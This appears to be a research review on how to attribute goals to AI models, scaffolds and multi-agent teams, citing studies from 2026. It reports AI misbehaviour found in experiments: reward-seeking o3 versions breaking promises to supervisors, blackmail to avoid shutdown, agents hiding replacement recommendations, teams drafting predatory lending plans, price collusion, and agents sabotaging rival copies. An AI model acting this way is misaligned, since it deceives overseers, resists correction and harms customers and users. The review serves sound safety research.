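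With a plain prompt, agents assigned the goal of profit ended with scores between 0.51 and 0.93, and agents assigned the goal of low emissions ended between 0.25 and 0.37. Telling agents that the assigned goal was their "one and only goal" greatly reduced drift. Agents had more difficulty when they had to pursue profit temporarily, as a step towards cutting emissions, and then change back. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 rounds of making money. In 240 runs, some over 90,000 tokens long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares after the change, although in the hardest conditions it kept a few that it should have sold.

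Arike and colleagues suspected that the agents were copying their own past behaviour. When they replaced the money-making phase with one equally long message that repeated a single token, most of the drift went away, so distance from the instructions was not the main cause. When they instead replaced the agent's past replies with gibberish, its performance fell as the amount of gibberish rose. They call this evidence only suggestive, because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

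Newer models drift much less. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) put several of them through 30 rounds of the same kind of pressure and saw almost no drift. They then let GPT-4o mini run until it drifted, and gave its transcript to newer models to continue for ten more rounds. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash kept investing against the instructions. Models that reason before they answer generally resisted better, but only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently.

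This is close to the experiment needed for the debate about Chalmers's thread, because the conversation continued on different weights. The thread's history predicted the next ten rounds better than the model's own record from a fresh start for Qwen, but worse for GPT-5.1. Which unit predicts better therefore depends on the model, and apparently on the task, because most models recovered when Menon and colleagues repeated the test in a simulated emergency room, where the agent only had to sort a queue of patients.

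Some apparent goal drift has another explanation. GPT-5-mini scored badly until the prompt spelled out that its budget included the shares it already held, after which it followed the goal consistently. In some runs, Menon and colleagues also rewrote the system prompt halfway through to give the agent the opposite goal. Qwen and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing the original goal. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the agent no longer does what its prompt requires, but someone who thought of the goal as belonging to the agent would say that it kept its goal when the prompt changed.

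The model can also influence the direction of drift. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) reports that coding agents readily abandoned instructions that conflicted with security or privacy, but were reluctant to abandon security or privacy when the instructions favoured them. The violations tended to increase as a run went on. If a model brings such values to every episode, a test of its first few replies could easily miss them.

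### Consistent and inconsistent mistakes

A single run can't show whether a mistake was part of a pattern. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, therefore repeated each task many times, usually at least 30, and divided the errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Suppose the best price for a kettle is £38 and the agent prices it 30 times from the same information. If it sets the price at £41 every time, its average squared error is 9, all of it bias. If it chooses £35 half of the time and £41 the other half, the average squared error is still 9, but the average price is right, so all of the error is variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence".

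They gave Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several sizes of Qwen3 tasks such as science questions, programming and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that was due to variance. Hard questions take more reasoning, which explains part of this. But among attempts at the same question, the longer ones were also less consistent, although about equally accurate. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions, but equally or less consistent on the hardest.

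Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AI systems fail at complex tasks, they will probably fail inconsistently, without pursuing any stable goal. This seems right about the model but too strong as a claim about a single episode. In the kettle example, the agent might try to clear the stock throughout each £35 run and to protect the margin throughout each £41 run. Variance between runs is evidence against attributing one goal to the model, but each run could still have its own goal. The result also concerns the proportion of error that comes from inconsistency, which can rise while the total number of mistakes falls.

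One of their experiments supports attributing goals to a larger unit. When they averaged several of o4-mini's answers to a question, the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, while the bias stayed the same. A group of runs can therefore pursue a target more consistently than any single run in it.

### What the later versions of o3 were after

A stable goal can sometimes explain behaviour that looks inconsistent. During reinforcement learning, an automatic grader scores each episode. A model might learn to do what its users and developers want, or to do whatever it expects the grader to reward. These two goals produce the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards what users and developers want.

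*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separates them by changing what a model believes about the grader. The researchers trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and style guides which implied that graders prefer one way of writing Python code and users prefer another. A second copy learned the reverse. If each copy writes code in the style it thinks the grader prefers, the model is putting the grader's preferences ahead of users'. The researchers used training to instil these beliefs because a capable model might disbelieve them or recognise a test if they were only stated in the prompt.

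The main subjects were four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points of one training run that included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law. How they chose among the other three changed much less.

In a second experiment, the documents put honesty in conflict with finishing the task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but the task then required that tool. The table gives the share of runs in which the model broke its promise.

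| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In both conditions, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as wanting the opposite of what the grader wanted. The late version therefore usually kept its promise when honesty would please the grader and annoy the leadership, and usually broke it when the reverse was true.

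Someone who saw one episode from each column would say that the late version wanted to be honest in one and to finish the task in the other. "It does what it thinks the grader rewards" explains both, so that goal describes the model's policy better than it describes either episode. Højmark and colleagues attribute reward-seeking to a model only on a particular kind of input, since a model may think about graders when it writes code but not when it chats. Their evidence is also limited to a single training run and mostly short programming tasks.

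A model's goal may also extend beyond the episode. Højmark and colleagues distinguish a model that wants the grader's approval for its own sake from one that wants approval as a means to something else, such as stopping its developers from modifying it. A good score in this episode could satisfy the first model, while the second cares about later episodes. Their test can't distinguish the two, because both do what the grader rewards while a grader is present. To distinguish them, a test would need a situation in which a bad score now gained the model something later.

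How developers train these models doesn't settle the matter either, because the grader scores episodes but training changes the policy. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), a small artificial policy was rewarded only for the quality of its actions, but a trait that happened to correlate with quality became more common during training. A real policy could presumably acquire a goal in the same way, even if no grader had rewarded that goal in any episode.

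### Goals and units that the tester chose

In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers decided in advance what the goal might be. In Arike and colleagues' experiment, the portfolio manager could favour profit or low emissions. If it had wanted a varied portfolio for its own sake, they would have recorded that as drift. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that something they didn't test, such as OpenAI's published rules for its models, might influence o3 more than the grader does. Hägele and colleagues can calculate bias only relative to a target they have picked. A good score shows that the chosen goal does better than the alternatives tested, but a goal that nobody included might do better still.

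The researchers also chose the unit, generally one run of one model in a fixed set-up. Some experiments vary this unit by changing the scaffold but keeping the same model. In *The Artificial Self*, Douglas and colleagues (2026) instead varied what they told a model it was, such as its weights, one running instance, or a persona. They found that this sometimes changed a model's behaviour as much as changing its goals did.

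That makes "self-preservation" an ambiguous result. Closing a conversation ends the instance but leaves the weights and the persona unchanged. Deleting the weights ends every conversation with that model, though the persona might continue on a successor. Training the model to have a different character can end the persona while changing the weights only slightly. An attack on the model's reputation might harm the persona without changing the weights at all. *When Personas Become Self-Relevant* (2026), a one-person hackathon project, is designed to test whether a small Llama model's reactions to shutdown, replacement and attacks on its reputation depend on how it relates to its current persona.

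A model that identifies with its weights and one that identifies with its persona might both resist a shutdown, and a tester could give them the same score for self-preservation. To find out what each was protecting, the tester would need to threaten one thing and spare the others, for instance by proposing to delete the weights after a new model had learned to play the same character. The model that identifies with its weights should still object, while the one that identifies with its persona would have much less reason to.

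## Experiments that change the scaffold and keep the model

Moving the kettle agent's model into other scaffolds would help show whether the interest in the margin belongs to the model or only to the agent. Several research groups ran such experiments in 2026, but most measured traits such as bias or flattery, and only a few came close to measuring goals.

### What a scaffold can change

*Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) compares the source code of 13 open-source coding agents and finds large differences in what the model reads, what it can do, what it remembers, and who or what chooses the next step. In Aider, the model can't call tools. The user picks the files it sees, and the software applies the model's edits. Moatless Tools has 37 kinds of action and can search through sequences of them, much as a program that plays Go searches through moves. In mini-swe-agent, the model has only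 a command line, although it can do most things with that.

In nine of the 13 agents, the model chooses what to do next, but in Agentless a fixed series of scripts does. By default, the scripts prompt the model for 20 separate repairs to a bug and then select one by majority vote. In one version, the model calls an editing tool, and the software returns the same success message whatever the model wrote. "It is trying to fix the bug" describes the whole system fairly well, even though the model gets no information about whether any of its repairs worked.

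The scaffold can also supply persistence, which is one of the usual signs of a goal. When Aider's edits fail a test, the software sends the error back to the model and prompts it again, up to a set number of times. A few lines of ordinary code cause this repetition, but someone reading the log would see a system that keeps trying to make the tests pass.

Memory varies just as much. When the context fills up, mini-swe-agent crashes, OpenCode deletes old tool results and then has a model summarise the rest, and Cline lets the model decide when to summarise. Five of the 13 agents keep nothing from one session to the next. Cline and Gemini CLI let the model write instructions for its own future sessions, so an aim it records in one session can still affect what the agent does in later ones.

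Changing the scaffold can also change which models the system uses. Ten of the 13 agents can send different steps to different models. In Codex CLI, a second model scores the risk of each action from 0 to 100, and the software blocks anything above 80. An experimenter who replaced Codex CLI with a simpler scaffold would also remove that second model, and couldn't be sure which change had caused any difference in the results.

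### From a model's answers to an agent's actions

Asking a model what it would do takes much less work than building an agent and watching it. Relying on its answers assumes that what it says about described situations carries over to its behaviour in real ones, inside a scaffold. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call this assumption "scaffold-generalization". They are interested in propensity, which is what a system tends to do rather than what it can do.

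In their example, a model reads in a questionnaire that it works inside an AI company, that a version with more safety training will replace it tomorrow, and that it could secretly copy itself. It must then say whether it would. A real agent would receive a cheerful email about the new version along with lunch plans and the fire safety policy, and nobody would ask whether it would copy itself. A model might therefore answer "no" but still copy itself when running as an agent, or answer "yes" but never connect the email with the chance to copy itself.

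Trivial changes of wording often change a model's answer, so when a model gives different answers about the same situation, some of them must be wrong as predictions. Models also often carry out harmful requests when acting as agents that they refuse in a chat. In the most relevant result, MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a misaligned model standard training from human feedback, after which it behaved well in chat tests but not in tasks where it acted as an agent.

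Other cited evidence gives weaker support for the idea that changing the scaffold changes the goals. One scaffold raised a model's success at an arithmetic puzzle from about 7% to as much as 74%, but that shows a change in skill, and the model may have been trying to solve the puzzle without the scaffold too. Agents from all the leading providers used blackmail to avoid shutdown, in up to 96% of cases, but we can't tell from that figure how the same models would have answered a questionnaire.

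Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young describe their arguments and evidence as preliminary, and accept that questionnaires may work for narrow risks in chat. They suggest checking a safety test by training a model to have a known bad tendency, putting it into various scaffolds, and seeing whether the test detects the tendency. They think alignment training has the same weakness as questionnaires, because developers mostly train models on short exchanges, and other people then put those models into scaffolds the developers have never seen.

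### Six models in four set-ups

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested scaffold-generalization on a large scale, using six models that were current in February 2026 and four sets of questions. The first three sets measured social bias, repetition of common misconceptions, and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The fourth measured whether models refuse harmful requests without also refusing harmless ones that sound alarming.

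Each model answered the questions directly and in three scaffolds. In ReAct, a common design, the model reasons, may call a tool, reads the result and continues. In the second scaffold, a copy of the model with different instructions criticises the first answer, and the model can then revise it once. In the third, map-reduce, the model splits the question into smaller ones, separate calls to the model ("workers") answer those, and a final call combines their answers.

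Gringras registered the hypotheses in advance and scored 60,112 responses. Overall, 75.9% of direct answers counted as safe, compared with 75.1% for ReAct and 75.0% for the critic. Both differences were within the 2 percentage points that Gringras had chosen beforehand to treat as negligible. The figure for map-reduce was 68.6%, which is 7.3 points below direct answers.

The ReAct result offers only limited reassurance, because the tools were a calculator, a scratchpad and a search of the question's own text, and the model used at least one of them in only about a quarter of the runs. The result is good evidence that extra reflection makes little difference on average, but much weaker evidence about a scaffold like the kettle agent's, which lets a model change prices and read the sales figures the next day.

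### The missing answer options

Three of the four sets of questions were multiple choice, and map-reduce usually left the answer options out of what it sent to the workers. Gringras recorded what the model received in 150 map-reduce runs. The options appeared in 75 of the original questions but in only 8 of the 423 inputs to the workers. The final call included the options again, but the model then had to match them to answers the workers had written without them.

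Suppose a passage describes a man and his grandfather who both had appointments, and the question is which of them forgot. The passage doesn't say, so the right choice is "can't be determined". A worker that receives only "Who is more likely to forget an appointment?" may well name the grandfather, and the final answer will then count as biased.

Gringras put the answer options back into every worker's prompt for 200 of the questions on bias and misconceptions. Opus 4.6 had answered 189 of these safely when asked directly and 157 under map-reduce. With the options restored, it answered 186 safely, recovering 91% of the loss. The recovery was 66% for DeepSeek V3.2, 63% for Mistral Large 2 and 40% for GPT-5.2, but Llama 4 recovered nothing. The new prompts also told the workers to consider the options, so the experiment can't precisely isolate the effect of losing the options.

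When Gringras separately turned multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones, the share of answers that resisted sycophancy rose from 33.7% to 53.3%, although the two formats needed different scoring methods. Part of the 7.3-point fall is therefore a measurement effect, because the scaffold changed the question the model was answering. People who use map-reduce still get worse answers, but that isn't evidence that the model became more biased.

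### One scaffold, opposite effects

The sycophancy results differ sharply between models. The table gives the percentage of answers that resisted the user's opinion. It leaves out Gemini 3 Pro because Gringras had no valid sycophancy data for it.

| Model | Direct | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5 | 41.6 | 45.5 | 45.8 |
| Opus 4.6 | 49.0 | 47.2 | 50.2 | 32.2 |
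| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6 | 41.4 | 37.0 | 30.4 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2 | 30.0 | 31.8 | 33.4 |
| Llama 4 | 11.0 | 10.8 | 15.6 | 29.8 |
| All five | 33.8 | 34.1 | 36.0 | 34.2 |

When asked directly, Opus 4.6 resisted the user more than four times as often as Llama 4 did. Map-reduce lowered Opus's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama's by 18.8, which left the two almost level. Someone who had seen only the direct answers would conclude that Llama was far more eager to please, and would be wrong about how the two compare under map-reduce.

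Gringras looked for an explanation in the smaller questions that the models wrote for their workers. Opus 4.6 included the user's politics, values or opinions in these questions for about half of the items, and Llama 4 did so for only about a quarter. Opus 4.6 resisted the user in 18.7% of the items where it included them and in 46.0% of the others. The analysis was exploratory, and the items may have differed in other ways, but it suggests that one scaffold can have opposite effects because the model writes part of its own input in map-reduce.

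The wording of a scaffold can also change a model's answers. Another experiment compared versions of a scaffold that made the same four calls to the model but gave increasingly insistent instructions to check for bias. The mildest version changed accuracy on the bias questions by less than 4 points. The most insistent lowered it for all six models, by 2.3 points for Opus 4.6 and 22.0 for Mistral Large 2. Even when the passage contained the answer, the share of "unknown" answers rose from 9.4% to 31.6%. It is simpler to say that the models followed the scaffold's instructions, some more closely than others, than that the scaffold gave them a new goal of avoiding commitment.

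None of these scores directly shows that a model has a particular goal. A model might choose the answer a user would like because its goal is approval, or because such answers usually follow such questions in its training text. Both explanations predict the same answers on the test. Gringras calls these traits proxies for safety, and didn't test scheming or deception. A large change in the sycophancy score does show that "it wants to please the user" predicts the model's answers less well in one scaffold than in another, but it doesn't show what goal the model has instead.

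### Ability that looks like a goal

A scaffold can also make a system more or less competent, which from outside can look like a change in its goals. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested five models in three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of assistant tasks that involve web search, reading files and multi-step reasoning. On the harder of the two levels tested, Claude Opus 4.7 got 56% of the answers right with ReAct and 84% with a scaffold that divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater. These scores exclude runs that a software fault spoiled. ReAct also had somewhat different tools, which may account for some of the gap.

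The scaffolds differed in how well they recovered from mistakes. When a tool call went wrong on the harder tasks, the ReAct agents still reached the right answer in 38% of runs, on average across the five models, compared with 57% for the agents with a planner, actor and rater. Starace suggests that this is because the rater can notice an error and send the work back, though this explanation hasn't been tested. An observer might instead describe the ReAct agents as giving up easily and the others as determined, even though both had the same question to answer.

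Experimenters can distinguish a change of goal from a loss of ability by giving the agent a different goal in the same scaffold. Suppose the kettle agent moves to a new scaffold and starts charging £36 when £38 would earn more. It may have stopped pursuing the margin or become worse at finding the best price. The owner could tell it to sell the remaining stock by Friday for as much as possible. If it misjudges that price too, it has probably lost some ability. If it gets that price right but returns to £36 when told to protect the margin, a change of goal becomes more plausible.

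*The Harness Is the Model* (2026) measured whether four models followed a bank's rules of conduct in five scaffolds ("harness" is another word for a scaffold). One model, qwen3.8-flash-next, complied in 93.6% of cases when a reviewer checked its work and in 82.1% when it had to search for the rules. The difference could come from a weaker goal of following the rules when nobody is checking, or from poor searching, since an agent that searches badly will break rules it never found.

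Coding tests show how far ability can depend on the scaffold. In *ReCreate* (2026), one model solved 184 software problems in at least one of five scaffolds, 147 in the best scaffold, and only 52 in all five. An agent may therefore fail to solve a problem even though it has the goal of solving it and its model could do so. *SchemeArena* (2026) tests inclination and ability separately. Some of its tests measure whether agents scheme of their own accord, and others measure whether they can scheme when given guidance.

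### Values in different scaffolds

*Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a direct test of goals. It contains 4,335 tasks in which an agent has to favour one value over another, without the task mentioning the conflict. Each task comes with two worked solutions, one for each value, and an AI judge scores the agent's actions against both. Because the agent has to act on its preference, its actions are better evidence about goals than a multiple-choice answer.

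Four models showed different priorities when answering multiple-choice versions of the tasks than when carrying them out. This supports Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young more directly than most of the studies they cite do. Dong and colleagues then ran three models in ReAct and three widely used products: Codex, Claude Code and OpenClaw. Moving from ReAct to Codex lowered GPT-5.4's score for closed-mindedness from 5.96 to 3.29 but raised Kimi K2.5's from 4.18 to 7.67. In OpenClaw, conformity rose from seventh to second among Claude Sonnet 4.6's priorities.

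Dong and colleagues conclude that changing the scaffold matters about as much as changing to another family of models. But they measure the effect of scaffolds by the change in a single value, and the effect of models by the difference between averages over many values, which naturally vary less. The models also differed widely on single values. Respect for authority scored 7.80 for Grok 4.20 and 2.09 for Gemini 3 Flash in the same scaffold. Chance probably explains some of the movement too, because the benchmark has only about 26 tasks per value on average. The cases where one scaffold moved two models' scores far in opposite directions are harder to dismiss.

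They also tried to get the models to prioritize five moral values in a new order. When they put the order in an ordinary prompt, an average of 1.3 values ended up in the intended place. When they put it in a "skill", a set of instructions built into the scaffold, the average was 3.7. The second figure is inflated because it uses the best scaffold for each model. Still, a model's apparent values seem to depend partly on where in the scaffold they are written.

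A single prompt can have a very large effect on one model and almost none on another. *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) used a test of whether an agent hides or plays down a recommendation to replace it when summarising the spreadsheet that contains the recommendation. Adding what the test calls an "agency" prompt raised the rate of this behaviour from 3% to about 90% for Gemini 3 Pro, but changed it by at most a few percentage points for the study's own models.

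One of those models distorted the summary in 13% of runs before its reinforcement learning. When the researchers deleted the lines in the prompt that gave the agent autonomy, let it influence the decision or threatened to wipe its weights, the rate stayed between 11% and 17%. The agent behaved much the same without the threat, which is evidence against interpreting the original 13% as a response to it.

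Some features of an agent seem to come from the scaffold, whichever model it uses. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) tested two models in three scaffolds and found that each scaffold had its own typical ways of failing with both models. Dong and colleagues looked for a similar pattern in values and didn't find one. An engineer may therefore be able to predict how an agent will fail from its scaffold alone, but would also need to know the model to predict the agent's priorities.

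### Averages and individual models

Gringras's results suggest that adding a critic won't change models' safety scores much on average, which is useful to someone who has to write a rule before knowing which models people will use. But the average is little help in deciding whether a goal attributed to one model will still apply after the change. Under map-reduce, the five models' resistance to sycophancy changed by −16.8, −4.2, +1.2, +3.3 and +18.8 points, while the combined score rose by only 0.4.

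Changes can also cancel out within a single test. Gringras included factual questions about AI as a control. Map-reduce changed the overall score on these by less than a point, but about 31% of the individual answers switched between right and wrong.

The results support attributing a trait to the model in some cases but not in others. GPT-5.2's resistance to sycophancy stayed between 41.6% and 45.8% in all four set-ups, so it is reasonable to attribute that level to the model, at least for scaffolds like these. Opus 4.6's resistance was just as steady in every set-up except map-reduce, so any figure for Opus should be reported with the scaffold used. A model can also be stable on one trait but not another. The critic hardly changed GPT-5.2's sycophancy score but lowered its score on the bias questions by 11.9 points.

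Opus 4.6's scores for direct answers and for map-reduce seem to conflict only when someone reports both as properties of "Opus 4.6". *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) points out that people make the same mistake with ability when they treat one score as a property of the model in one place and of the agent in another. On one coding test, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code. A shop owner who reads that a model is good at pricing, or doesn't flatter its users, needs to know what software the testers put around it.

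## Experiments with teams of agents

A scaffold can also run several copies of a model as a team. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for some models, a team of copies is more willing than a single copy to help with requests such as exploiting a bank's poorer customers, even though the team's members can check one another.

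### The same model alone and in a team

Researchers gave the same 12 tasks to a single agent and to a team of agents running on the same model. Team members had different roles, could communicate, and worked towards a common goal.

In ten of the tasks, the team was a consultancy writing a proposal for a client. Shen and colleagues based the clients' requests on cases in which US federal agencies had taken action against companies, so each request had a profitable answer that would harm people. The consultants emailed one another, and one of them wrote the proposal. To make the comparison fairer, the single agent received a list of the same roles and had to simulate a discussion between them before writing its proposal.

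The other two tasks were to write software. One program had to recommend 50 news articles that would get many views without spreading misinformation, but the false articles in the collection tended to be more popular. The other had to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, without missing cases or spending too much. Neither program could fully meet both of its aims. A project manager divided the work between coding agents, which approved one another's parts.

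AI graders scored the proposals from 1 to 7 for business value and for ethics, using Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models as the ethical standard. With Claude Opus 4.1, teams did better than single agents on business value but scored 2.92 points lower on ethics. Some of this gap came from refusals, which got the best ethics scores and were more common among single agents. Without the refusals, the gap was still 2.27 points.

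People who rated 74 of the proposals found the same gap. They didn't know which system had written each one, and they were told to judge what would happen if a company carried it out, so cautious wording earned no credit. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave the single agents' proposals an average of 0.72 and the teams' 0.38. Each proposal had only one rater, and the raters weren't ethicists, but their ratings make it unlikely that the gap is just a quirk of the AI graders.

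The loan task illustrates these scores. A bank explained that its most profitable customers were often poorer households and minority communities, who refinanced their loans and paid late fees, and it wanted more such business. A single agent refused to target these people and proposed financial education and clearer fees instead. A team proposed finding them by zip code, selling them loans with 18-month refinancing cycles, and keeping records to defend the policy to regulators. The single agent's ethics score for this task was 1.0 out of 1 and the team's was 0.35, according to Shen and colleagues' blog post about the study.

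### Divided tasks and ignored objections

Shen and colleagues identified two main causes from the transcripts. One is that dividing up a task narrows what each agent thinks about. Consultants with broad roles raised ethical concerns, but those who only had to search the web or project revenue generally didn't. A single agent saw the whole request and always considered the ethics explicitly.

In one run of the news task, an agent on the team wrote documentation which said that the system should minimise the spread of misinformation. A different agent wrote the code that ranked the articles:

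priority = 0.7 × misinformation score + 0.3 × confidence

The program put the articles with the highest priority first, so it recommended the ones it rated most likely to be false. This order would have made sense for a list of articles for a moderator to check. Misinformation made up 88% of the program's recommendations, compared with 20% for a single agent's program, and it got 4.1 million views, compared with 2.7 million for the single agent's. Neither of the two agents saw the other's work.

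The formula doesn't include views, though someone who saw only those results might say that the team wanted views and didn't care about the truth. The list was popular only because false articles in this collection were popular. If readers had preferred true ones, the same code would have done badly on both views and accuracy.

The other cause is that objections didn't spread. Some consultants ignored emails from colleagues who raised ethical concerns, then left those colleagues out of later emails. Agents who refused to take part also dropped out of the exchange, so the agent writing the proposal heard mostly from those who had carried on. The procedure strongly influenced the result, as it does when voting agents reach a decision that most of their premises contradict. The software teams were more deferential. In another run of the news task, an agent devised a strategy that maximised misinformation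 and asked a second agent to approve it. The second agent had written a more balanced algorithm, but approved the strategy without comment.

### Models and tasks without the gap

The gap in ethics scores between single agents and teams depends heavily on the model. Shen and colleagues repeated the experiment with Claude Opus 4.5 and put all the scores on a scale from 0 to 1. The gap shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 in the consultancy tasks and from 0.15 to 0.01 in the sepsis task. In the news task, single agents and teams both improved by 0.21, so the gap stayed at 0.14.

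Claude Sonnet 4 had gaps about as large as Opus 4.1's, but the two GPT models mostly had none. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics both alone and in a team. GPT-5-mini's agents often failed to send emails in the right format, so its teams barely functioned. Scoring the GPT models by OpenAI's published rules showed a gap in only a few scenarios, including the loan task. Shen and colleagues claim only that a single agent's good behaviour sometimes doesn't carry over to a team, and their results support that.

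The team's structure mattered much less. Across 90 randomly built consultancies of 3 to 16 agents, some with a strict hierarchy and some with none, the ethics scores depended mainly on how many agents had prompts telling them to ignore ethics.

Using a more capable model doesn't reliably narrow the gap between teams and single agents either. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, gave the two software tasks to five Claude models, each working alone and as a team of one manager and eight coders. In the sepsis task, the program written by a team of Claude Mythos Preview agents, the most capable of the five models, had a detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the program written by a single agent. For Sonnet 4.6, the difference was about 1 point. In the news task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. So a developer can't predict how a team will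 behave from tests of the model alone, or even from tests of the same team on another task.

### Another goal or a lost constraint

These results could mean that the team has a goal its members lack, such as profit at the customers' expense. Alternatively, the team may have the same aims as a single agent, but a constraint got lost as the agents passed work to one another.

Groups of agents can lose important information even when they have no rival goal. In an experiment from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), four agents had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates, and had nothing to gain from choosing the wrong one. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, but each agent also knew something the others didn't. A single agent with all the facts nearly always chose correctly. Groups running on Claude Mythos 5 did so about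 85% of the time, and groups running on the other models between 17% and 36% of the time.

To study how teams go wrong, Srinivasan and colleagues had a model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, noticed that it was missing patients, and tried to fix it. In the sepsis task, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on average, but only 4 points higher after the researchers controlled for these three behaviours. They call this pattern diffusion of responsibility, the term psychologists use when bystanders each leave it to someone else to help. The behaviours explained much less of the gap in the news task. Because the researchers didn't assign the behaviours at random, they also may not be the cause of the gap.

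This suggests that a constraint can be "lost" in two ways. In some runs, no agent noticed the problem. In others, an agent saw that the program was missing patients but treated this as outside its job. In those runs, the team still knew about the constraint, but it no longer affected what any agent did.

Asking agents to review one another's work didn't reliably help, even when their prompts told them to look for safety problems. The best remedy was for the manager to write a document setting out the safety requirements and make one coder responsible for the whole program's safety, with permission to change any file. In the sepsis task, this raised the teams' scores by 32 points, to slightly above those of single agents. If the teams had been determined to save money, they might have resisted more. But a coder responsible for safety brings a safety goal as well as information, so the result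 is also consistent with the team's goal having changed.

A cleaner experiment changes only the message passed from one agent to the next. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, studied office tasks in which a first agent correctly identified a step required before the work could continue, such as a security review before sending out a file. The handoff to the last agent often still mentioned the missing approval, but described it as a formality. When Sun and colleagues replayed 64 of these handoffs, the last agent took the forbidden action 85.2% of the time, but it never did so when they restored the full requirement. The effect is this large partly because the last agent was instructed to trust the handoff and not to treat mere caveats as a reason to stop. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a single agent that had to plan the reversal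 of a faulty software update without carrying it out. Two runs began with the same two steps and diverged only after one of them had lost the instruction.

Still, an agent that wants profit but obeys explicit rules would also stop when someone restored the rule. To tell the two readings apart, we would need to know whether teams lose all constraints equally or mainly the inconvenient ones.

One could test this by giving the kettle shop's team three rules: prices must be in whole pounds, never fall below £35, and never rise above £40. The first rule hardly affects the margin, the second protects it, and the third limits it. The team then does the same job many times, and the experimenter counts how often it loses each rule. If it loses all three equally often, the team is just bad at passing on rules. If it loses the £40 limit far more often than the others, something is selecting against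 that limit, and a margin goal becomes a better explanation.

The experimenter could then remind the last agent of the £40 limit but leave a loophole, such as a compulsory packaging fee. A team that had only forgotten the limit should go back to charging £40 or less, while one pursuing a higher margin would be more likely to add the fee. A single agent would have to take the same test, because it might add the fee too.

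For now, the lost constraint seems the better explanation of the software results, especially the news program that promoted the articles it was meant to avoid. The consultancy results are mixed. In the loan task, the ethical objections reached the final proposal, where they became a plan for defending the policy to regulators. That looks more like working around a constraint than forgetting it. But the bank had asked for a strategy it could defend against accusations of predatory lending, so the proposal could also be predicted from the goal of giving the client what it asked for, which a single agent can have too.

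### Colluding sellers

The agents in these teams were supposed to cooperate, but Anthropic also ran a pricing game in which three to eight agents sold the same product, paid the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost at once and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. They still colluded without any direct channel, using a public list of offers to match one another's prices to the penny.

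"Each seller wants its own profit" and "the group wants high prices" both predict this result, but they make different predictions when the sellers change. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, patient LLM agents kept prices above the competitive level, while short-sighted ones priced competitively. Going from two sellers to five delayed the collusion and made it less robust. When LLM agents faced sellers using Q-learning, an older reinforcement learning method, prices were still near the competitive level after 1,000 rounds.

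Sellers who each avoid a price war to protect their own profits would behave in roughly this way. To predict the same results from a group goal, we would also have to specify how patient the members are, how many there are and how they learn. The individual agent is therefore the better unit here, as long as we account for how its rivals are likely to react.

But a regulator may still see the pattern most clearly in the group as a whole. According to *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026), sellers with ordinary prompts set less stable prices, and their collusion showed up only in the aggregate. Each seller colluded steadily only after the researchers optimised the prompts for profit.

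The model the agents share can also affect how they behave. When Anthropic's agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone does better if everyone cooperates, they all settled on the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same time, which cut their total reward. A group trying to maximize its joint reward wouldn't have done that. Copies of one model tend to make the same choice in the same situation. In another experiment, for example, 18 out of 30 agents independently gave a branch of their code the same name. This tendency may also explain some of the matching prices, in which case they are weaker evidence of a shared aim than they seem.

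### Three agents with incompatible instructions

Anthropic also put three copies of one model on separate machines and told each to translate the same program into a different language. The program ran on a fourth machine, and none of the copies knew about the others. The agents soon noticed that something kept undoing their work and assumed the interference was deliberate. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down the rival versions, and disguised their own software as a rival's.

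All three agents had the same weights, but each pushed for a different language, so the model alone is a poor unit for predicting their conflict. The agent together with its instructions is a much better unit, because its instructions indicate which version it will defend.

How the fight ended depended much more on the model. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times with each model. With Mythos 5, 98% of the runs ended in a truce, often after one agent locked the others out and then let them back in. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, in most runs the fight ended by force or didn't end. All the models had the same instructions, so the tendency to make peace seems to belong to the model, at least in this scaffold.

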